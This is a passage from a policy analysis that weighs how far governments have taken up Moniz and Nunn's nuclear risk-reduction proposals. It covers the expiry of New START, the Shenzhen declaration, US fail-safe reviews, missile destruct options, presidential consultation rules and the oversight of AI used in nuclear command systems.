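Finally, Moniz and Nunn wanted leaders to renew the principle that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev stated in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They regarded it as a building block for the end of the Cold War, and hoped that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states would endorse it and then take practical steps.

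### What governments did

Governments fully carried out two of the proposals, the New START extension and the five-power declaration. On missile defence and weapons in Europe, they have mostly moved in the opposite direction. Kroenig and Rosenstein's *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (Atlantic Council, 2025) and CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* describe much of this change. Both papers favour a larger or more varied American arsenal.

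| Proposal | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Liaison group with Congress | Not in place by December 2020, when Moniz and Nunn proposed it again |
| Crisis talks including nuclear commanders | Partial: US–Russian strategic talks in 2021, which the war ended; a military channel reopened in February 2026 |
| New START extended to 2026 | Done in 2021; the treaty has since expired |
| Deployed weapons cut to about 1,400 | No announced cut and no matching Russian pledge |
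| Cyber red lines | No agreement; in June 2021 Biden gave Putin a list of 16 sectors that he wanted off limits |
| Space data exchange | No agreement; the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group was still calling for a "new space dialogue" in February 2025 |
| Missile-defence transparency | Reversed: Trump's 2025 "Golden Dome" order covers attacks from major powers, where earlier policy aimed at limited attacks, as Kroenig and Rosenstein explain |
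| Rethink of forward-based weapons | American bombs remain in Europe; Russia's stock of shorter-range weapons has grown by 25% since 2010, according to CSIS |
| Renewal of the Reagan–Gorbachev principle | Done by all five powers in January 2022; China, Russia and the United States repeated it in November 2026 |

The proposed ceiling of 1,400 deployed warheads was modest. According to the State Department's treaty data for September 2021, the United States was already below it with 1,389, while Russia had 1,458 and would have had to remove about 60. The United States could therefore have announced the lower ceiling with little sacrifice, though doing so might not have achieved much.

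Russia's total has since gone up. *Russia Has Deployed a Record Number of Nuclear Warheads* (Kaduk, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine *Focus*, reports an estimate of 1,796 warheads from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the treaty's number, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Militarnyi's *China, Russia, and North Korea Increase Deployed Nuclear Warheads, NATO Holds Steady* (2026) describes the wider trend in the institute's figures.

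### The end of New START

Biden and Putin extended New START in February 2021, days before it expired. The treaty capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers and allowed only one extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. The two governments therefore had five years to negotiate a replacement. At Geneva that June, the presidents reaffirmed the Reagan–Gorbachev principle and opened a strategic stability dialogue. Their delegations met twice more before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Washington then broke off the talks.

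In 2023 Putin suspended on-site inspections and other verification under New START. Moscow promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. Trump later cited the suspension when he said the treaty was "being grossly violated", according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Trump Rejects Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's deployment limits for a year after the treaty expired. The White House press secretary said this sounded "pretty good", but Washington gave no formal answer before the treaty expired, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Trump rejected the offer on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty ended, saying he wanted a "new, improved and modernized Treaty". He also wanted the new treaty to include China, according to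 Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026).

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) blames Washington's wish for a better agreement that included China. This is a Russian account, but it fits the warning Moniz and Nunn gave in 2020 about negotiations that try to cover too much. China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

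### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Military contacts have recovered more than arms control has. In February 2026 the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military dialogue, after General Alexus Grynkewich, the head of US European Command, met Russian and Ukrainian officers in Abu Dhabi. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the US military said the aim was to avoid miscalculation and escalation, which is almost exactly the case Moniz and Nunn made in 2019. An emergency line for avoiding clashes had stayed open while the higher-level talks were suspended. In November, Grynkewich, who also commands NATO's forces in Europe, expected further progress on military questions in Abu Dhabi, according to Vedomosti's *NATO Commander in Europe Counts on Progress in Military Talks* (2026).

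This channel connects two countries' armed forces, but Moniz and Nunn wanted NATO as a whole to take part. It is still the closest their proposal for crisis talks has come to succeeding, although it resulted from efforts to end a war that the proposal was partly meant to prevent.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in October that the two countries had no dialogue on nuclear arms beyond occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia and the US Have No Arms Control Dialogue, Ryabkov Said* (2026). A month later, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation, but set no date or agenda. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

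The day after the summit, Ryabkov said it might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti, *Ryabkov Assessed the Possibility of Resuming Dialogue on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

### Does talking reward aggression?

Critics of the Shenzhen summit think it gave Putin something valuable for nothing. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London said Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the meeting a betrayal of the United States. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine, and the summit's declaration did not mention the war.

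Moniz and Nunn can reply that most of their programme carries much less prestige than a summit, since two generals discussing a bomber flight do not make a ruler respectable. The emergency military line also stayed open during the war while Western sanctions remained in force, so a government can talk to a country while punishing it.

Moniz and Nunn's programme does need summits, though. They wrote that only dialogue between the two presidents could give officials the political space to talk. In Shenzhen, Putin got the prestige immediately, while the nuclear dialogue was left for later. If that dialogue never takes place, Eyal's complaint will be hard to answer.

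The 2019 essay puts the blame on the West and mostly passes over Russia's own refusals to talk. In January 2024 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected an American proposal to resume arms-control talks because of American support for Ukraine. A policy of talking out of necessity works only if both governments consider talks necessary, and Moscow may see more advantage in keeping its opponent frightened than in reassuring it.

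### The case for a larger arsenal

Kroenig and Rosenstein think New START's limits are too low. The United States will soon have to deter two countries with arsenals as large as its own, since China will probably have as many deployable warheads as the United States by the mid-2030s. The United States targets an enemy's leadership, military forces and war industry, so a growing Chinese force adds targets. Weapons assigned to Russia cannot cover those targets at the same time, and one rival might attack while the United States was occupied with the other.

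They conclude that Washington could not extend the 1,550 limit, and their argument applies even more strongly to a limit of 1,400. They leave the right number to classified analysis. In the short term, they would put more warheads on existing land-based missiles, which CSIS estimates could carry twice as many as they do now. They would also restore submarine launch tubes and bombers that New START had taken out of nuclear service. They want a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines because Russia and China have far more shorter-range weapons than the United States.

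The proposal for 1,400 looks dated. Moniz and Nunn made it before satellite photographs revealed China's large new missile fields in 2021. By February 2025, the group statement they co-signed asked only that Washington and Moscow not exceed current levels.

But New START limited Russian weapons as well as American ones. If both countries add warheads, the United States may end up with more weapons and more targets to cover. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, argued for a one-year extension in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026). She also said that such a stopgap would help Washington pursue arms control with Beijing, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. CSIS dismisses Putin's offer as "hollow" because it had no verification. That objection is fair against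 relying on the limits for long, but weaker against trying them for a year, since the United States could have kept its ability to add warheads.

The deeper disagreement is about what kind of mistake would start a war. Kroenig and Rosenstein fear that an enemy will think the United States lacks the means or the will to respond. They want to threaten the enemy's leaders, nuclear forces and command systems, partly to limit the damage if war comes. Moniz and Nunn are worried about an enemy wrongly believing an attack has begun. It will more readily believe a false warning if American weapons are aimed at its command bunkers.

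Extra warheads on land-based missiles make this worse. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. Attacking a missile that carries one warhead uses up more warheads than it destroys, but attacking a missile that carries three destroys more than it uses, which gives the attacker a reason to strike first. Additional weapons on submarines at sea would create less of this incentive, so the danger of a larger arsenal depends partly on where the weapons are based.

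The two programmes overlap only on measures to reduce risk. Kroenig and Rosenstein expect China to refuse a treaty with numerical limits, but they still support such measures, including notifying rivals of missile launches.

### What the 2022 declaration was worth

On 3 January 2022 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states affirmed the Reagan–Gorbachev principle. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons. CSIS concludes from this that Russian commitments "remain of little value", but the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group argued in 2025 that the war had made the statement more urgent and that leaders should keep reaffirming it.

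Russia did not literally break the declaration, because the text concerned nuclear war and Russia has fought with conventional weapons. But its threats relied on other governments believing that it might fight a nuclear war, which it had just agreed must never be fought. The absence of nuclear use since then does not prove that the declaration worked, because fear of retaliation or of losing China's support would explain it at least as well.

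The episode is therefore a strong reason not to treat a declaration as evidence of what a government will do. Moniz and Nunn wanted to use one to begin a negotiation, and the episode is a weaker objection to that. In 1987, two years after the original statement, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let inspectors confirm it. The 2022 statement led to nothing comparable. Even the treaty is weak evidence that the 1985 statement had an effect, since Reagan and Gorbachev might have signed it anyway.

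The Shenzhen declaration repeats the sentence and has drawn similar doubts. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a *Newsweek* analysis, Croucher (2026) points out that the only war the declaration mentions is a nuclear one that hasn't happened. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation "positive" but told Reuters that disarmament diplomacy needed action.

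CSIS itself sees some promise in a more specific agreement among the three presidents, because breaking a personal and very public commitment might be damaging. The precedent is the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, in which Washington and Moscow promised to avoid threats that could endanger peace. Four months after signing it, the United States put its forces, including its nuclear forces, on worldwide alert to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops into the Arab–Israeli war.

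## Fail-safe reviews and other safeguards a state can adopt alone

A fail-safe review is a state's comprehensive check of its own nuclear systems for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. Reviewers might ask whether a submarine crew could fire without an order, whether a forged order would pass as real, or how much time a president would have to question a warning. They examine equipment, procedures and the reliability of the people who handle the weapons.

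Moniz and Nunn took up the idea of fail-safe reviews as arms control was breaking down. Steven Andreasen, who worked on arms control at the White House in the 1990s and now advises NTI, points out in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024) that a government can hold a review without any agreement, treaty or verification. Verification matters when one country gives something up in return for another's promise. The United States can put better locks on its missiles without Russia doing anything, and the locks make Russians safer even if they never hear about them.

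### The 1992 review

Dick Cheney, defence secretary under George H. W. Bush, set up the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction at Nunn's urging. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee*, it had working groups on security, technology and risk reduction. Five study groups supported it, covering policy, weapon systems, command and control, remote destruction of weapons, and "positive control devices" (locks). To keep some independence, the committee heard from experts outside government, had teams play the attacker and considered dissenting views.

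Its mandate combined two demands under the label "assure/assure-against". A nuclear weapon must work promptly when the president orders its use, and must not work otherwise. A device that helps meet one demand often makes the other harder to meet.

The conflict is clear on submarines, which are supposed to be able to retaliate even after an enemy has wrecked the government's communications. That is a reason to give the crew everything it needs to launch, but the crew could then also launch without an order. The committee considered coded electronic locks for all nuclear weapons at sea, and NTI finds "compelling evidence" that the Pentagon fitted them to its ballistic-missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. If the code has to come from shore, an enemy who cuts the link can stop the submarine from firing. The United States accepted that risk. Britain long ran its missile submarines without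 such codes and relied on the discipline of their crews, so it isn't obvious how best to balance the risk of an unauthorized launch against the risk of being unable to retaliate.

Andreasen credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent wrongful use, but the locks are the only major one clearly confirmed in public records. According to at least one public statement, the Pentagon also clarified its procedures for emergency action messages, the coded orders that go out to nuclear forces. The government has released the report only in redacted form. A paragraph on measures with China is entirely secret, and little is public about what the committee recommended on destroying missiles in flight or on most of the command system.

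### From a newspaper article to an act of Congress

In December 2019 Moniz and Nunn asked Congress to demand reports on whether American safeguards against unauthorised use were adequate. A year later, in "Sleepwalking Toward the Nuclear Precipice", they asked Biden for a full review of command, control and warning, including ways to give officials more time. Moniz and Nunn (2021) added details in a *Washington Post* article, *Biden should do more to prevent the accidental launch of nuclear weapons*. They suggested certifying the safety, security and reliability of nuclear systems at least every two years, raised the possibility of destroying a missile after a mistaken launch, and proposed a joint centre where countries would share early-warning data and notices of missile launches.

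The joint centre is the only one of these safeguards that a state cannot set up alone. Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to open one in Moscow, but it never opened.

Biden signed the 2022 defence authorisation act less than six weeks after the article appeared. Section 1644 required the defence secretary to arrange an "independent review of the safety, security, and reliability of covered nuclear systems", similar to the 1992 review. The bill was already far along in Congress when the article came out, so NTI's earlier work with legislators probably did more than the article to secure the review.

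NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* interpreted the act as requiring an independent federal advisory committee. Moniz and Nunn reported in 2023 that the Biden administration had put two non-profit research organisations, RAND and MITRE, in charge of the work under the Pentagon's direction. Both do a great deal of work for the Pentagon, so they know its systems well but are less independent of it than a panel of outsiders would be.

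The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. Andreasen, writing that September, expected the results in the autumn and said the next president would have to make sure officials carried out the recommendations. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of the recommendations. Outsiders therefore know less about this review than about the 1992 review, and can't tell whether anyone has acted on it.

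### Destroying a missile after launch

No president can call back a nuclear missile after launch. The 1992 study group looked at fitting destruct devices to long-range missiles on land and at sea, to cruise missiles, and later to bombs and short-range missiles. It arrived at five options, which the NTI summary lists only by name: passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. Judging by the names, an active-destruct weapon would destroy itself when it received a signal, while an active-enable weapon would disable itself unless it received a signal to continue.

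Such a device could help with the error that Moniz and Nunn fear. Suppose a false warning shows missiles 30 minutes away, the president orders a launch after 20 minutes, and American missiles leave their silos five minutes later. At minute 30, nothing lands, and the American missiles still have about 25 minutes to fly, so there is time to destroy them. But their rocket motors have burned out by then and the warheads are about to separate, so each warhead would need its own device. Russia's satellites would also have detected the launch, and its leaders would have to decide whether to believe an American promise that the missiles were about to self-destruct. The bi-national option may have been meant to address this by giving both governments a part in destroying the missiles.

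The obvious objection is that an enemy could steal the signal, wait for the United States to retaliate and then destroy the retaliating missiles in flight. Even a rumour of such a theft might weaken deterrence. An enemy could defeat an active-enable design just by jamming its signal. Spies might steal launch codes too, but a rival has much more to gain from a code that disarms the United States than from one that starts a war.

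The engineering is less of an obstacle. American test missiles already carry destruct devices, and controllers used one on a Minuteman III that malfunctioned over the Pacific in November 2023. A government could limit the harm from a stolen destruct code by fitting the devices only to its land-based missiles, which it might launch on warning of an attack. Its submarines would still deter an enemy who had the code.

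### Consultation before a president orders nuclear use

An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and no statute limits that power. In a December 2019 NTI paper, *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, Moniz and Nunn proposed that the president consult senior officials before any nuclear use, including the secretaries of defence and state, the attorney general and the military commander of the nuclear forces. The president would also consult the leaders of both parties in Congress when possible. All of them would advise the president, but none could veto the decision.

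The rule would apply to retaliation as well as first use, with an exception for self-defence when there is no time to consult. Moniz and Nunn wanted the time for consultation to depend heavily on the size of the reported attack. This makes sense because a handful of missiles could not destroy the American arsenal, so the president would not need to decide right away.

Moniz and Nunn also suggested that Congress could require its own authorisation for the first use of nuclear weapons, except in response to an attack on the United States or its allies that had begun or was imminent. They opposed requiring authorisation for every use because it could weaken deterrence. They acknowledged that the law on war powers is unclear. They also proposed a permanent council of congressional leaders, so that the people the president consults in a crisis would already know and trust one another.

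The exception for self-defence removes much of the protection against a false alarm, because a president whose screens show a massive attack will conclude there is no time to consult. The rule would do more to restrain a rash first strike, or a hasty response to a small reported attack such as the two missiles that screens initially showed on 3 June 1980. It would also apply to the last step of Moniz and Nunn's Kaliningrad story, because NATO would have time to talk before answering a single low-yield weapon.

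In their 2021 *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on Nuclear Use Authority*, Moniz and Nunn asked Biden to make guidance of this kind a top priority. Neither Biden nor Trump has announced any.

### The campaign for reviews in other countries

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2023, the EASLG, whose conveners still included former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov, called on all nuclear-weapon states to hold their own fail-safe reviews. Two months later, Moniz and Nunn made the case on their own in "Confronting the New Nuclear Peril", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the dangers that had prompted the American review "almost certainly exist in other capitals", as NTI quotes them. They proposed repeating the American review perhaps every five years and sharing declassified parts with the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states. They also suggested that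 the United States, Britain and France commit to reviews at the G7 summit in Hiroshima that May, but the summit produced no such commitment.

NTI and its partners have since held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Russia isn't on that list, although it has one of the two largest arsenals and makes the first mistake in the 2019 scenario.

The group statements have become milder. In February 2025 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group said every nuclear-armed state should carry out reviews "as a matter of urgency", and asked the leaders of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to prepare statements committing to fail-safe. The joint statement of 13 February 2026 calls for stronger safeguards, which "could include" reviews, and says the five "should consider" a joint statement at that spring's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference.

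The softer wording may have helped attract a wider range of signatories. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Supporting Nuclear Fail-safe* (2026) reports 75, including a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief and two Chinese experts. The European Leadership Network's full list includes only one person under Russia, an independent researcher.

The five do not appear to have made the statement. On 21 May the United States, France and Britain issued one without China and Russia, encouraging all five to hold talks and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference ended the next day, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. A dispute over wording about Iran was an important reason, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament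 looks even further away* (2026) also describes divisions among the five. The five still cooperated to remove disarmament commitments from the draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*.

No other nuclear-armed state has announced a fail-safe review. Responses from China and South Asia have come from experts. Zhu Junwei, of the Grandview Institution in Beijing, wrote a December 2024 article titled "Nuclear Fail-Safe: An Opportunity for the World". Grandview is one of NTI's partners, so the article is not evidence of the Chinese government's view. In a 2025 commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the Pakistani scholar Adil Sultan discussed fail-safe reviews alongside South Asia's own approaches to risk reduction.

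In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it. India's air force held an inquiry and dismissed three officers for not following procedures. A fail-safe review would go further and examine why three officers' lapses were enough to launch a missile.

Former American officials and NTI staff held their third and latest meeting on fail-safe with Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing on 9 and 10 November 2026. Everyone attended in a personal capacity. NTI says they worked on principles for how reviews should operate and compared views on the risks of AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems might be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements.

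### Judging a secret review

A government that discovers how its own missiles could launch by mistake has good reason to keep that secret, so outsiders can't tell a thorough review from a superficial one. This matters little if the purpose is a better lock on a weapon, which works whether or not anyone abroad believes in it, but much more if the purpose is to reassure a rival so that its leaders will be slower to believe a warning of attack. The EASLG lets each state decide what to share. A government could at least publish who carried out its review and how many of the recommendations it has adopted, which would help an attacker very little.

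A state could also adopt an outside standard. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year.

The historical record is far too short to show that the world's arsenals meet such a standard. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear launch is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a constant annual risk as high as 3.7%. Reviewers would instead have to estimate the probability of each fault and combine the estimates, and the result would depend heavily on whether they treated the faults as independent. Other governments would still have to trust those estimates, although a published method would let them criticise the assumptions.

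### Can a review keep up with AI?

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, argues for a new kind of review in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, September 2026). Earlier reviewers could assume that nuclear systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. Williams thinks AI may undermine both assumptions. She also thinks governments need to find out where else AI is used, including in intelligence analysis and targeting.

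The European Leadership Network's commentary *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests that a fail-safe review should test whether someone could corrupt the data or the software's output, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. It also recommends that states repeat the reviews as the technology changes. The commentary supports the Rome Declaration, which a gathering of Nobel laureates and others adopted in July 2026 and which calls for reviews to protect nuclear forces from unauthorised control or manipulation by AI.

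Regular reviews alone may be too slow to keep up with AI. The last American review ended more than two years after Congress ordered it, and ChatGPT came out during that time. If reviews happened every five years, engineers could replace a model many times between reviews. Certification every two years, as Moniz and Nunn proposed in 2021, would shorten the interval, but engineers could still replace a model before the next certification.

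The problem is manageable inside the nuclear systems themselves, because the armed forces decide when to change the software. The US Air Force ran part of its nuclear command network on eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. It could similarly leave an AI model unchanged until a replacement had passed tests in simulations of both false alarms and real attacks.

Intelligence software outside those systems is harder to control, because it can affect nuclear warning without anyone planning it. A review would therefore have to set permanent rules, such as requiring a register of every AI system whose output can feed into a nuclear decision and a new test whenever one of them changes. Later reviews could check whether people were following the rules. The testing would need permanent staff who understood both AI and nuclear operations. Williams warns that the people building the most advanced models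 generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.
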